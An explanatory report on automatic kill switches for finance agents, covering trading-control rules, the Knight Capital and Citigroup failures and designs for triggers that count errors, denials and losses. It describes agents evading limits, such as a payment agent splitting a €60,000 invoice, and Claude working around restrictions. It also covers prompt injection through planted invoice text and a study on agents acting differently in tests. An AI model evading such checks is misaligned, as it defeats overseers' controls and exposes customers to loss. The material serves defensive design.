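# Kill switches for autonomous software agents in finance: automatic halting and operational resilience rules

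## Software agents in finance and what it means to stop one

A software agent is a program that chooses and carries out actions on other systems without a person approving each one. Banks, brokers and payment firms use agents to place orders, send money and change customer records. A kill switch is any mechanism, manual or automatic, that stops an agent from acting. An automatic halt is a stop triggered by a rule, without a person having to decide. For example, a bank might program its systems to suspend an agent after twenty refused payments in five minutes. Trading firms and their regulators have dealt with runaway programs for more than a decade. Agents that run on language models are newer to finance, where supervisors also insist that firms keep their services running.

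Some agents follow fixed rules that a programmer wrote in advance, while others rely on a language model, which receives a goal in words and works out the steps. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) describes the second kind as breaking the goal into sub-tasks, choosing and calling tools such as databases, checking the intermediate results and revising its approach. In *The Mills Review*, the UK's conduct regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), describes firms moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them. This shift matters more for halting than the underlying technology does, because a system that only recommends actions can make errors without moving any money.

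Three agents serve as examples throughout. A trading algorithm reads market prices and sends buy and sell orders, usually by fixed rules. A payment agent instructs the bank to pay invoices or transfer requests that are due. An account agent is a language model that reads customers' messages and handles them using software tools, which are functions it can call to look up a balance, change an address or issue a refund.

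### One action from start to finish

Suppose the payment agent finds a supplier's invoice for €48,000 in its queue. It writes an instruction to debit one account and credit another that day. The instruction is still only a proposal and has had no effect outside the agent.

The proposal goes to a permission check, a separate piece of software that compares it with what the agent may do. For a payment, the software checks that the agent may debit the account, that the supplier is on the approved list, and that the amount is under the limit for a single payment, say €50,000, and fits within what remains of the daily limit. If any of these conditions is not met, the software issues a denial, which blocks the action but leaves the agent running. A rule-based agent may send the same proposal again at whatever rate its programmers allowed. A language-model agent may look for another way to reach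 its goal, for instance by splitting an invoice for €60,000 into two payments of €30,000, each of which passes the check.

If the check allows the instruction, the bank's payment system debits the account and sends the money. This payment is a side effect, a change the agent makes in the outside world. Placing an order on an exchange and changing the address on a customer's record are also side effects. Some are harder to undo than others; staff can correct an address in a moment but may never recover a payment to a fraudster. Last, a log records the proposal, the check's answer, the result and the time of each. The log should include denied proposals so that they can be counted under a rule that halts the agent after too many denials.

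A stop can act at several points on this path, and each leaves something out of its reach.

| Point on the path | What the stop does | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|
| Before the proposal | Suspends the agent or cuts off its supply of tasks | Instructions the agent has already sent |
| At the permission check | Refuses everything from the agent, by cutting its limits to zero or withdrawing the keys that give it access | Instructions that have passed the check and are waiting |
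| Between the check and the side effect | Cancels payments still in a queue and orders that have not yet traded | Payments and trades that have gone through |
| After the side effect | Nothing; staff can only repair the damage, by recalling a payment or trading back | The side effect itself |

The permission check is the most dependable of these places to stop an agent, because a stop there works whatever the agent does next. TechTarget, a trade publication, recommends keeping the whole kill switch outside the agent's own reasoning for a related reason. It argues that an agent that can ignore a stop command will ignore it. The article's reasoning doesn't support so strong a claim, but the advice is still sound because a malfunctioning program may also fail to run its own stopping code.

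A stop at the check also suits agents that a firm has bought, because the firm controls the keys to its own accounts even though it may have no access to the supplier's model. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that, under the FCA's guidance of November 2026, the regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible for compliance whether the firm built the system or a supplier provided it.

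### Five things people call a kill switch

Vendors, regulators and journalists use the term for measures that vary widely in scope. The narrowest is the denial described above, which blocks a single action. The €60,000 payment does not go out, and the agent moves on to the next invoice.

Pausing for human approval holds an action until a person approves or rejects it. The agent can often carry on with other work while that action waits. Firms usually reserve this control for large or unusual actions. The Euro Banking Association (2026), an industry body, includes such checkpoints for critical decisions in its conditions for deploying agents safely, along with explicit limits on what an agent may decide. The weakness is that if the agent produces requests faster than staff can read them, either the work backs up or people start approving requests without looking.

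Stopping an agent takes away its ability to act at all. TechTarget distinguishes a hard stop, which cuts the agent's network connections and revokes its keys, from a quarantine, which suspends only one problematic session or queue of transactions. After a run of odd refunds, a quarantine could freeze a single customer's conversation with the account agent, while a hard stop would end all of the agent's conversations, including those going well.

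Sometimes a fault lies in something that many agents share, such as a model, a software update or a supplier, and the firm needs to stop all agents of that kind because stopping them one by one is too slow. Large American banks did something similar in October 2026, but to other companies' agents. After reports of AI agents gaining unauthorised access to customers' accounts, JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Citigroup, Wells Fargo and Morgan Stanley restricted third-party agents or blocked them completely. According to Daly (2026), in *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI*, they did so because they had difficulty telling what a customer had authorised from what a rogue agent was doing. People made that decision without an automatic rule. A complete block also shuts out the agents that customers had properly instructed.

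When prices move too far too fast, exchanges can impose a market-wide halt, which suspends trading for everyone, including humans. Software agents keep running but cannot trade in that market. In *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, asked whether markets need comparable guardrails to limit or stop trading if faulty AI models cause a meltdown. She worries that agents that respond alike to the same prompts could amplify volatility in a crisis, which no single firm's kill switch would deal with. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the Bank's Financial Policy Committee took up the same concern in November, examining what happens if many agents react to similar information or interact across institutions.

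Of these five, only stopping one agent and stopping all agents of a kind are kill switches in the strict sense. Refusals and approvals restrain an agent that is still running, and a market-wide halt acts on the market rather than on an agent. The term "circuit breaker" is used even less consistently. Exchanges use it for market-wide halts, TechTarget uses it for any automatic trigger that isolates a misbehaving agent, and programmers use it for a component that blocks calls to a failing system and later lets a few through to test whether it has recovered.

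### Why firms want the halt to be automatic

The main argument for automatic halts is speed. If a payment agent releases two payments a second and an operator needs five minutes to notice an alarm, work out what is wrong and press a button, 600 payments will go out before the agent stops. At an average of €2,000 each, that leaves €1.2 million to recover, even if nobody was careless. The usual real example is Knight Capital, an American broker that lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes in 2012 when its trading software malfunctioned.

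In an interview carried in The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025), Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, said the new risk of AI agents comes from "the ability for something to be done at pace". Albu reports that the FCA, in later guidance, expects firms to understand how much autonomy their systems have and what controls they need in real time and under stress. A manual button alone is unlikely to meet that expectation when the agent is much faster than the person watching it.

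Firms could avoid the problem by requiring human approval for every action, but they would lose most of the benefit they wanted from an agent. Breeden doubts that firms can realistically have a person check everything an agent does. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance similarly finds that the volume and speed of AI-written code make manual review increasingly ineffective. That finding applies to payments only by analogy, but 55% of the financial firms in the Centre's survey named loss of human oversight as a leading risk.

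Many permission checks examine one action at a time, so they are not enough on their own. An account agent with a refund limit of €100 can issue forty refunds of €90 and pass every check. Chris Dimitriadis of ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, told Daly that testing an agent has to cover the whole sequence of its actions as well as the individual steps. An automatic halt can apply the same idea while the agent is running, by adding up refunds, errors, denials or losses over time and stopping the agent when the total gets too high.

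### How widely financial firms use agents

The most detailed recent figures come from the UK. For the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the Bank and the FCA surveyed banks, insurers, investment firms and others, and 105 firms answered the full set of questions. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) sets out the results. Some 80% of those firms had deployed AI agents, but the headline covers a lot of software that only advises:

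- 80% used agents to support human decisions.
- 46% had agents that carry out actions within predefined rules.
- 22% had agents that need human approval for certain actions.
- 2% had agents with broad autonomy, able to start and finish actions with little human involvement at the time.

The 46% matters most for automatic halts, because those agents already produce side effects. However, no more than 9% of firms used agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers, or planned to within a year. Automated messages to customers were more common, at 16%. According to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times story, JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself.

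Other surveys give different results. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance questioned 352 financial firms worldwide between October 2025 and January 2026. It found that 52% used agents in some form, with 29% running pilots and 23% at a more mature stage of deployment. Use was higher among financial technology companies (57%) than traditional institutions (45%). Participation was voluntary, the firms assessed themselves, and the sample leans towards smaller institutions, so the true share across the industry could well be lower. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit body, reported in June 2026 that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those gave them autonomy, according to CIO Dive. That is much higher than the British 2%, probably because the surveys define autonomy differently. An agent that acts alone within fixed rules may count as autonomous in one survey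 and not in the other.

The surveys cover AI agents, so their low figures for trades and payments would mostly exclude rule-based programs that send orders to an exchange. For the purpose of stopping them, those programs are software agents too. Software was placing orders without individual approval long before AI-driven agents were.

The British survey also found that 94% of the firms had company-wide policies or standards for AI, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring of their systems. An automatic halt depends on monitoring to supply the signal that triggers it.

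### Operational resilience

Operational resilience is a firm's ability to keep its important services running through failures and to restore them quickly when they do stop. Supervisors ask for it because customers and other firms depend on those services. If a bank's payments fail on payday, wages do not arrive, whatever the cause. In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has made resilience a legal duty since 17 January 2025. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) judges that cyber and operational risks have risen significantly, and adds that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them. A kill switch guards against such failures, but it also interrupts the service. Halting the payment agent blocks its good payments along with the bad ones, unless the bank has a fallback, a manual or simpler automatic process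 that takes over the work. Protective measures have caused outages before. Breeden cites the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, which disrupted firms in 2024. The harm from a halt depends heavily on how much of the service runs through the agent. A bank that sends a tenth of its payments through one can use a sensitive trigger, while a bank that sends all of them needs a fallback ready before it switches the trigger on.

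## Kill switches in trading: the first required by law

Trading algorithms were the first software agents in finance that the law required firms to be able to stop. In the United States, a 2010 rule requires brokers to block orders that would break preset limits. EU law has required what it calls "kill functionality" since January 2018. During a trading failure at Knight Capital in 2012, almost nothing stopped the erroneous orders automatically. In 2022, a Citigroup trader clicked past hundreds of warnings on a mistaken order before automatic controls caught most of it.

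### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. It settled its case with the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the failure in detail.

The program that failed was an order router. It received customers' orders, known as parent orders, and sent each one to exchanges as one or more child orders. The router still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped sending child orders when the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that count to another part of the router's code without testing whether Power Peg still worked.

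In July 2012 Knight installed new code so its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors. Knight intended the new code to replace Power Peg, and reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers, and nobody noticed because Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check.

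From 8:01 a.m. on 1 August until the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails about an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, staff generally did not read them, and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, seven servers handled their orders correctly, but on the eighth the reused flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because it no longer counted what it had traded. Another part of Knight's systems detected that the parent orders were complete but did not pass this information to the router.

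In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades covering more than 397 million shares. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It eventually lost more than $460 million.

Knight's staff had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, so they tried to repair the router while it was still trading. They made the problem worse when they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which then started running Power Peg too.

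### Which limit would have stopped it

The emails were the earliest chance to stop the router. Knight had not used Power Peg for nine years, so there would normally have been no messages about it. A trigger set to fire on the first message would have halted the router 89 minutes before the market opened. The SEC says only that including these messages in Knight's monitoring could have prevented the losses. Someone would have had to decide in advance that this error mattered, which is easier to see in hindsight.

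Comparing the orders the router received with those it sent out would have worked without such foresight, and the SEC lists this check among the controls Knight lacked. If the router had checked the shares traded against the shares ordered, it would have stopped each of the 212 orders as soon as it was filled. The threshold needs no tuning, because a router should never buy more than the customer asked for.

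Knight had also set a $2 million position limit on the internal account where the unwanted trades collected, but had not linked that limit to anything that could stop orders. The positions reached about $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, an average of nearly $2.5 million a second. At that pace, the account would have passed its limit within the first second. A $2 million position that lost value at the same rate as the rest would have lost about $140,000. The positions probably did not grow so evenly, and orders already at the exchanges would have added to them. But at the same average rates, even a halt one minute late would have kept the loss to about $10 million.

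Instead, Knight relied on people watching a screen. Its monitoring tool displayed positions but not the limits on them, generated no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight did have automatic shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies if they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits. It had also had an earlier warning in October 2011, when a desk traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. According to the SEC, Knight fixed that problem without considering whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

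### The American market access rule

Knight's failure broke a rule that was already in force, Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC adopted in November 2010. It requires brokers and dealers with access to exchanges and other trading venues to have controls reasonably designed to block orders that would take a customer, or the firm itself, over a preset credit or capital threshold. The controls must also be reasonably designed to block erroneous orders, meaning duplicates and orders whose price or size is out of range, either alone or together with others sent over a short period. The firm must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. Knight's chief executive had certified only that the firm had "processes" to comply, and the SEC found that certification inadequate.

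A capital threshold works as an automatic halt once a firm links it to its order system, which then blocks any order that would exceed it. The SEC applied the rule this way, faulting Knight for thresholds that did not stop orders and for having no procedure to halt its router when the router behaved abnormally. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, the law firm's reading of the order for other brokers, includes such a control. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty, under 3% of what the failure had already cost Knight, in its first enforcement action under the rule.

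### What EU law requires

EU law is more specific about the controls themselves. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually known as RTS 6, sets out what investment firms must do if they trade by algorithm. It adds detail to MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services. The main controls on orders and algorithms are these:

| Control | What sets it off | What follows |
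|---|---|---|
| Kill functionality (Article 12) | A decision by the firm | The firm cancels any or all of its unexecuted orders |
| Price, value and volume limits (Article 15) | An order outside the set range | The system blocks or cancels that order |
| Message limit (Article 15) | Too many new, changed or cancelled orders | The system stops sending the excess messages |
| Execution throttle (Article 15) | A set number of repeated executions | The trading system switches off until a designated staff member re-enables it |
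| Real-time monitoring (Article 16) | Signs of disorderly or unexpected trading | Staff receive an alert within five seconds and must respond |
| Post-trade controls (Article 17) | For example, too much exposure to market or credit risk | The firm takes appropriate action, which may include shutting the algorithm down |

Article 12 gives the kill switch its legal name but does not require an automatic halt. The firm must be able to cancel its orders immediately at every trading venue, and must know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each one. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national supervisors, adds in a published answer that a single decision should be enough to withdraw all orders or any subset. Cancelling orders does not stop a faulty algorithm from sending new ones, so the firm also needs a way to shut the algorithm down. Article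 14 requires the firm to be able to do this without causing disorderly trading. The firm must also have another way to manage the remaining orders and positions.

The execution throttle comes closest to an automatic halt in the strict sense, since it disables the system and keeps it off until a person intervenes. It could have stopped Power Peg if Knight had counted each repeated round of child orders as an execution. RTS 6 lets the firm decide how many executions trigger the throttle.

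Article 16 requires both the trader in charge and an independent risk function to monitor the algorithm in real time. Alerts must be generated within five seconds, but the response is required only "as soon as possible". At its average pace, Knight's router would have made about 7,400 trades and built up a $12 million position in five seconds, before anyone began to respond. Real-time monitoring therefore cannot replace the blocks in Article 15 when an agent trades this fast.

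Each year the firm must assess its algorithms and controls. The risk management function writes a validation report, internal audit checks it where the firm has such a function, and senior management approves it. The firm must then fix any deficiencies. The assessment must include a stress test of the trading systems, the kill functionality and the limits at twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. Controls need testing under load because they can slow down, as Knight's monitoring tool did when volumes were high.

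RTS 6 also applies to firms that let clients trade through their systems. These firms must check clients' orders themselves, keep sole control of the limits, and be able to stop the orders without relying on the client to halt a faulty algorithm.

The American and EU rules both let firms set the size of their own limits. The American rule focuses on the result, keeping bad orders off the market, and requires the chief executive to personally certify the controls. The EU rules require specific controls, including the throttle and a deadline for alerts. Supervisors can more easily check whether a firm has a control than whether its design is reasonable, but a firm can have all the required controls and still set the limits badly.

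### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Citigroup's London trading firm had limits in place when one of its traders made a mistake on a UK public holiday. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million, but typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for their value. This created a basket worth $444 billion.

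The trader checked the total in one box on the screen. The box's price feed was down, so the software used a price of minus one and the box displayed minus 58 million, close enough to the number the trader expected. Other boxes displayed the correct total.

At 8:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Some came from hard blocks, which an individual trader cannot override, but most came from soft blocks, which the trader can dismiss. The trader could cancel everything or override all the soft warnings at once, and overrode them without scrolling down. A warning about the size of the whole basket was at the bottom of the list, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the arm of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks and large investment firms. That warning did not give the total because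 the market data were missing. A last confirmation box showed that what remained was worth about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

The FCA's figures show where the basket went:

| What happened | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trader entered the basket | 349 | $444bn |
| Hard blocks stopped orders before they left the order system | 58 | $248bn |
| Trading system rejected orders because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7bn |
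| Trading system suspended orders after they began to trade | 242 | $163bn |
| Orders stayed live until the trader cancelled them | 42 | $24.6bn |
| Shares sold before the cancellation | parts of 283 | $1.4bn |

The hard blocks checked each stock order separately, with limits of $2 billion and 200 million shares, and none covered the basket as a whole. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on whole baskets since 2013, and by 2022 its limit was $4 billion. The mistaken basket was 111 times that size, and the FCA concluded that the same block in London would have cancelled all of it. Citigroup added such a block 11 days after the error.

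Another control suspended trading in a stock if its price moved too far after the order arrived. Citigroup had raised this threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and did not review it until after the error. At 15% the control suspended only eight orders, and the FCA found it would have suspended more at 5%. A firm that loosens a control during a crisis should set a date to review the change.

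The trader's choice of an algorithm that spread the sales over the day also limited the damage. In the 14 minutes before the cancellation, the algorithm sold less than 1% of the $189 billion it had received. Even so, a leading index of European shares fell just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

Human monitoring contributed little. The trading system issued 284 alerts about orders above $25 million, but the desk receiving them was covering for colleagues on leave and did not escalate them. Meanwhile, that desk was phoning other traders and reading newswires to find out why the market had fallen. A second monitoring team used software that filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. The team emailed a warning 20 minutes after the trader had found the mistake and cancelled the basket.

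The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling. The second fine was the authority's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the authority. The authority also criticised Citigroup for testing its systems one at a time, without following an order through all of them. An end-to-end test might have exposed the missing basket limit.

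### Blocks that can and cannot be overridden

The soft blocks at Citigroup failed because the trader could dismiss hundreds of them with one click. Human approval can fail in the same way. Soft blocks are even weaker for a software agent, because a warning may make no difference if the agent has permission to dismiss it. A useful soft block therefore has to notify a person.

RTS 6 allows a firm to override even a hard block in exceptional circumstances, for a specific trade, if risk management verifies the order and a designated person authorises it. In practice, a hard block differs from a soft one because someone other than the trader or program that sent the order must lift it.

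The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined trading firms' compliance with the UK's version of RTS 6. According to Global Trading's *FCA flags gaps in algo governance, testing and surveillance*, all of the firms had pre-trade controls on orders, but some had not clearly defined or documented who was responsible for those controls.

The EU's most detailed guidance on these blocks is ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, published on 26 February 2026. It follows a 2024 review of firms' controls that ESMA and national supervisors began after a 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets. ESMA reads RTS 6 as requiring hard blocks, and it strongly recommends soft ones. A limit that a trader or trading desk can override does not count as hard, even if it temporarily stops the order. Traders also must not be able to get round a hard block by splitting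 an order into smaller ones, as the payment agent did with its €60,000 invoice.

Soft blocks should have lower thresholds and warn monitoring staff as well as the trader. ESMA recommends making them take some effort to dismiss, such as retyping the order details. That would have made the 711 warnings at Citigroup much harder to dismiss.

ESMA also expects firms to apply size limits to both parent and child orders, and to keep a running total of the child orders so that they do not exceed the parent. The running total, which ESMA says is meant to prevent loops in the algorithm, is the check that Power Peg lost in 2005.

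The briefing is not binding, and national supervisors do not have to explain why they depart from it. In its *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, the law firm CMS still advises firms to treat ESMA's briefing as a clear statement of what supervisors expect. The advice is sensible because supervisors may use the briefing in inspections and much of it interprets binding duties.

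### Suppliers, testing and AI

A firm that buys or outsources a trading algorithm remains fully responsible for it under RTS 6. ESMA concludes that the firm must be able to suspend or end the trading without the supplier's consent or help, so a kill switch that only the supplier can operate is not enough. The firm should also help set the limits, since a supplier's standard settings may allow more risk than the firm wants.

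ESMA wants firms to test their limits before using them, after major changes and after any incident that suggests the limits may not work. Firms should record how often each limit fires and use the figures when they revise it. Changing the kill switch's logic, a threshold or an alert trigger can be a material change, as can retraining a machine-learning component, and a material change requires the firm to test the algorithm again. ESMA warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested.

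The briefing mostly applies existing rules to AI. Neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 mentions AI specifically, so ESMA suggests that supervisors look at how firms deal with it in the annual self-assessment. RTS 6 already requires compliance staff to have a general understanding of how the algorithms work, and ESMA infers that firms must be able to explain how AI affects the algorithms' decisions. When setting their limits, firms should also consider the full range of signals that an AI model might produce. The EU's AI Act does not currently class AI-based algorithmic trading as high-risk, although the list of high-risk uses is subject to annual review.

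This is fairly light guidance for language-model agents. Hard blocks on price, size and number of orders should still work, because they do not depend on how the agent reached its decision. The duty to explain is harder to meet, and ESMA does not say how much explanation is enough.

### Agents that do not trade

None of these rules requires a kill switch for the payment agent or the account agent. RTS 6 covers algorithms that decide some feature of an order for a financial instrument, such as its price, timing or quantity, and the American rule covers brokers' access to trading venues. The EU rules apply to banks that trade by algorithm as part of their investment services. A bank can therefore be legally required to be able to cancel its trading algorithm's orders, but have no equivalent duty under these rules for the agent that pays its customers' invoices.

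The EU rules on algorithmic trading cover more programs than firms might expect. ESMA considers it algorithmic trading when a program sets the price or quantity of orders, even if a person approves each one. RTS 6 therefore applies to such a program, although the need for approval means it is not a software agent by the definition used here. The rules do not cover a program that only tells a trader about an opportunity, as long as no algorithm then carries out the trade.

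ESMA also expects investment firms that do not use algorithms to have controls against erroneous orders, based on their general duties under MiFID II to manage risk and keep their services running. It encourages these firms to adopt the limits in Article 15 where appropriate, but those limits still apply to orders, not to payments or customer records.

The broader duties come from DORA. The European Union's *Article 6 Amendments to Directive 2014/65/EU* (2022) added DORA's resilience requirements to MiFID II's article on algorithmic trading, so trading systems must meet them as well as the trading rules. A payment agent at an EU bank must also meet DORA's requirements, but the detailed list of controls in RTS 6 doesn't apply to it.

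A bank could still borrow from that list by disabling the payment agent after a set number of repeated payments, checking the running total against the invoices due, and letting only a designated member of staff switch the agent back on. Article 12 would be less useful because an instant payment goes through within seconds, whereas an order can wait on an exchange for hours before it trades, which leaves time to cancel it.

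## What an automatic trigger counts: errors, denials, losses and unusual behaviour

A trigger combines a measured signal with a threshold. RTS 6 names several signals for trading algorithms, including order size and message count, but a bank has to choose its own for a payment or account agent. It can measure technical errors, money lost or moved, the rate of actions, repeated identical actions, departures from the agent's usual behaviour, and denials. Denials are the hardest to interpret, because an out-of-date supplier list and an agent trying to bypass a control can produce the same count.

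### Errors and money

A technical error is a call that fails, for example because the payment system times out or a database rejects a badly formed request. Errors show up within seconds and reveal broken connections, expired keys and bad software updates. They don't reveal mistakes that the receiving system accepts, such as a payment to the wrong supplier or Knight Capital's unwanted trades.

An error count doesn't show where the fault lies. When the payment network is down, an agent that is working properly fails on every call. Stopping it may still be right, because a timeout doesn't show whether the payment went through, and an agent that retries may pay twice.

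Losses measure the harm directly, whatever caused it. A trading firm can revalue its positions every second, so it sees a loss almost at once. A bank may not learn for weeks that a payment went to a fraudster, until the real supplier asks about the unpaid invoice. For payments and refunds, the amount moved is a more useful signal than the amount lost, because the bank knows it as soon as the agent sends the instruction. A cap on the daily total would catch the account agent's run of €90 refunds.

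The trigger's total should add purchases and sales together instead of subtracting one from the other. Knight built up $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, but its unwanted purchases exceeded its unwanted sales by only about $350 million. Signals based on money also miss actions that move no money. If a fraudster persuades the account agent to change the address on a customer's record, the loss comes later, possibly through another system.

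### Speed, repetition and habit

The rate of actions is easy to measure because nobody has to decide whether any action was correct. If a payment agent normally pays 40 invoices an hour and suddenly pays 40 a minute, the count shows the change within a minute or two. A rate limit catches runaway programs but misses an agent that makes one bad payment an hour. It can also trigger on busy days, such as the end of the month, unless the firm allows for them.

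Repeated identical actions reveal loops and duplicate payments, often by the second or third repetition. The execution throttle in RTS 6 uses this signal, but it is hard to define which actions are "identical". A rule that compares only the payee and amount would stop two genuine orders for the same goods, but adding the invoice number would make it miss a supplier's invoice that someone entered twice under different numbers. With a language-model agent, the firm should compare the fields of the action and ignore the agent's wording, which can vary each time.

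Comparing an agent with its own history can catch problems that nobody foresaw. The account agent might start using a tool it has never used, or change customers' phone numbers just before issuing refunds. This comparison could also have flagged Knight's "Power Peg disabled" emails. However, the firm first needs a record of normal behaviour, which a new agent doesn't have, and a change of model can make the old record useless. An agent that has been wrong since its first day will look normal, and one that gets worse slowly may shift the baseline.

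### Denials

A denial blocks an action before it does any damage. Firms still count denials, because an agent that keeps attempting forbidden actions may also be doing harmful things that the permission check allows. The count is less useful when an agent has very wide permissions, since it will then produce few denials however badly it behaves.

A run of denials can have several causes, which leave different patterns in the log:

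| Cause | Pattern in the log | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong permission setting | One rule refuses many ordinary actions, often after a change of settings or the start of a new kind of task | Every payment to a new supplier fails because nobody added it to the approved list |
| Loop | The agent attempts the same action with the same details again and again | The check refuses one invoice 300 times in ten minutes |
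| Manipulated input | The agent attempts actions unrelated to its task soon after reading a particular message or file | After opening an invoice, the agent tries to pay an unknown account |
| Search for another route | The agent tries different actions or tools to reach the same result | After a refusal for €60,000, the agent proposes two payments of €30,000 |

Wrong settings may be the most common cause of repeated denials. In the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a second AI model called a classifier reviews many of the agent's actions before they run and blocks those that look risky. According to Anthropic's documentation, repeated blocks usually mean that the classifier lacks context about the user's systems, and the remedy is to list the code repositories, storage and domains that the organisation trusts. This is a developer's account of its own coding product, but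 lists of approved suppliers also go out of date. Halting a payment agent because of an outdated list would be a false halt, and the firm would need to correct the list rather than the agent.

Loops are easy to recognise in the log, but their cause may lie outside the agent. The trade publication SecurityWeek reports that in one of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, a Claude model could no longer complete its task and tried to abandon it, but a flaw in the test setup prevented it from doing so. A firm should give its agents a way to report that a task is impossible, and log each use of it. Otherwise an agent that would have given up may keep producing denials.

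Manipulated input usually means text an attacker has planted in an email, invoice or web page to give a language-model agent new instructions. To recognise this in the log, staff need to know what the agent read just before the first denial. The permission check should not rely on the same text, or the attacker could mislead the check as well as the agent. When Claude Code sends actions to its classifier for review, it leaves out the contents of files and web pages the agent has read, so hostile text in them can't manipulate the classifier directly.

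### Agents that work around a refusal

Agents sometimes try to get around restrictions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the cases it describes into four categories, two of which involve this behaviour. In one, Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that was not freely available. In the other, it got around limits on its web-fetching tool. Anthropic reports that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact and considers them significantly less severe than the security incidents it disclosed earlier that year.

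These cases came from tests and the company's own use, so they may not show how often a bank's agent would do the same. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose, whether correctly or incorrectly, changed its results substantially. A bank that sets its denial threshold from test runs alone could therefore start from a misleading figure.

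Workarounds cause a particular problem for a rule that counts denials, because a successful one ends the run. The payment agent's log might look like this:

```
10:02:11  invoice 881  pay €60,000  DENIED: over €50,000 limit
10:02:19  invoice 881  pay €30,000  allowed
10:02:24  invoice 881  pay €30,000  allowed
```

The log contains one denial followed by two successes, which a rule that only counts denials would classify as a recovery. To catch the workaround, the trigger has to group the entries by invoice and compare their total with the limit that caused the denial. The total is €60,000 at 10:02:24. If the software checks the total before it releases the second payment, only half of the money leaves the bank.

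An agent that tries something different after a refusal isn't always evading the rule, though. Claude Code's classifier blocks some commands to delete files because it is unclear what they would delete. The block clears when Claude writes out the exact location, which meets the purpose of the rule. Likewise, a payment agent that adds a missing invoice number is correcting its mistake, while one that splits an invoice to get under a payment limit is evading the rule. To help distinguish these cases, the log should record which rule blocked the action, the action's details, the task and what the agent had just read.

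An automatic trigger should also count actions that a check rejected separately from actions denied because the check itself failed. When Claude Code relies on Anthropic's server to review an action and gets no verdict, it denies the action. That is the safe choice, but the denial is evidence of a technical fault, not of anything the agent did wrong.

### Four ways to count

The simplest rule counts denials in a row. It works with errors or any other yes-or-no signal too.

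```
after each action:
    if denied: streak = streak + 1
    else:      streak = 0
    if streak >= 3: halt
```

A rule that halts an agent after three consecutive failures reacts quickly to a sudden fault, but a single success resets the count. A language-model agent that looks up a balance between forbidden attempts will never reach three if the lookups count as successes. The firm can prevent this by counting only actions with side effects.

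A running total doesn't reset after a success:

```
after each action:
    if denied: total = total + 1
    if total >= 20: halt
```

A running total of denials catches an agent that mixes allowed and forbidden actions, but it doesn't account for how many actions the agent has attempted. Twenty denials in 25 actions suggest a serious fault, while twenty in 20,000 may be ordinary. The firm also has to decide when to reset the total. A coding session has a natural end, but a payment agent may run for months, so the firm might reset its total each day.

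A rolling window deals with volume by measuring the share of recent actions that failed:

```
after each action:
    add the outcome to the window
    if the window holds more than 100 outcomes: drop the oldest
    if the window holds at least 20 outcomes
       and failures / outcomes >= 0.5: halt
```

Without the 20-call minimum, a failure on the first call would count as a 100% failure rate and stop the agent. The 100-call window also slows the trigger. If the last 100 calls all succeeded and every call then fails, the failure rate reaches 50% only after 50 failures.

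A weighted score can combine different signals and treat some as more serious than others:

```
weights: timeout = 1, ordinary denial = 2,
         denied payment to an unknown account = 5,
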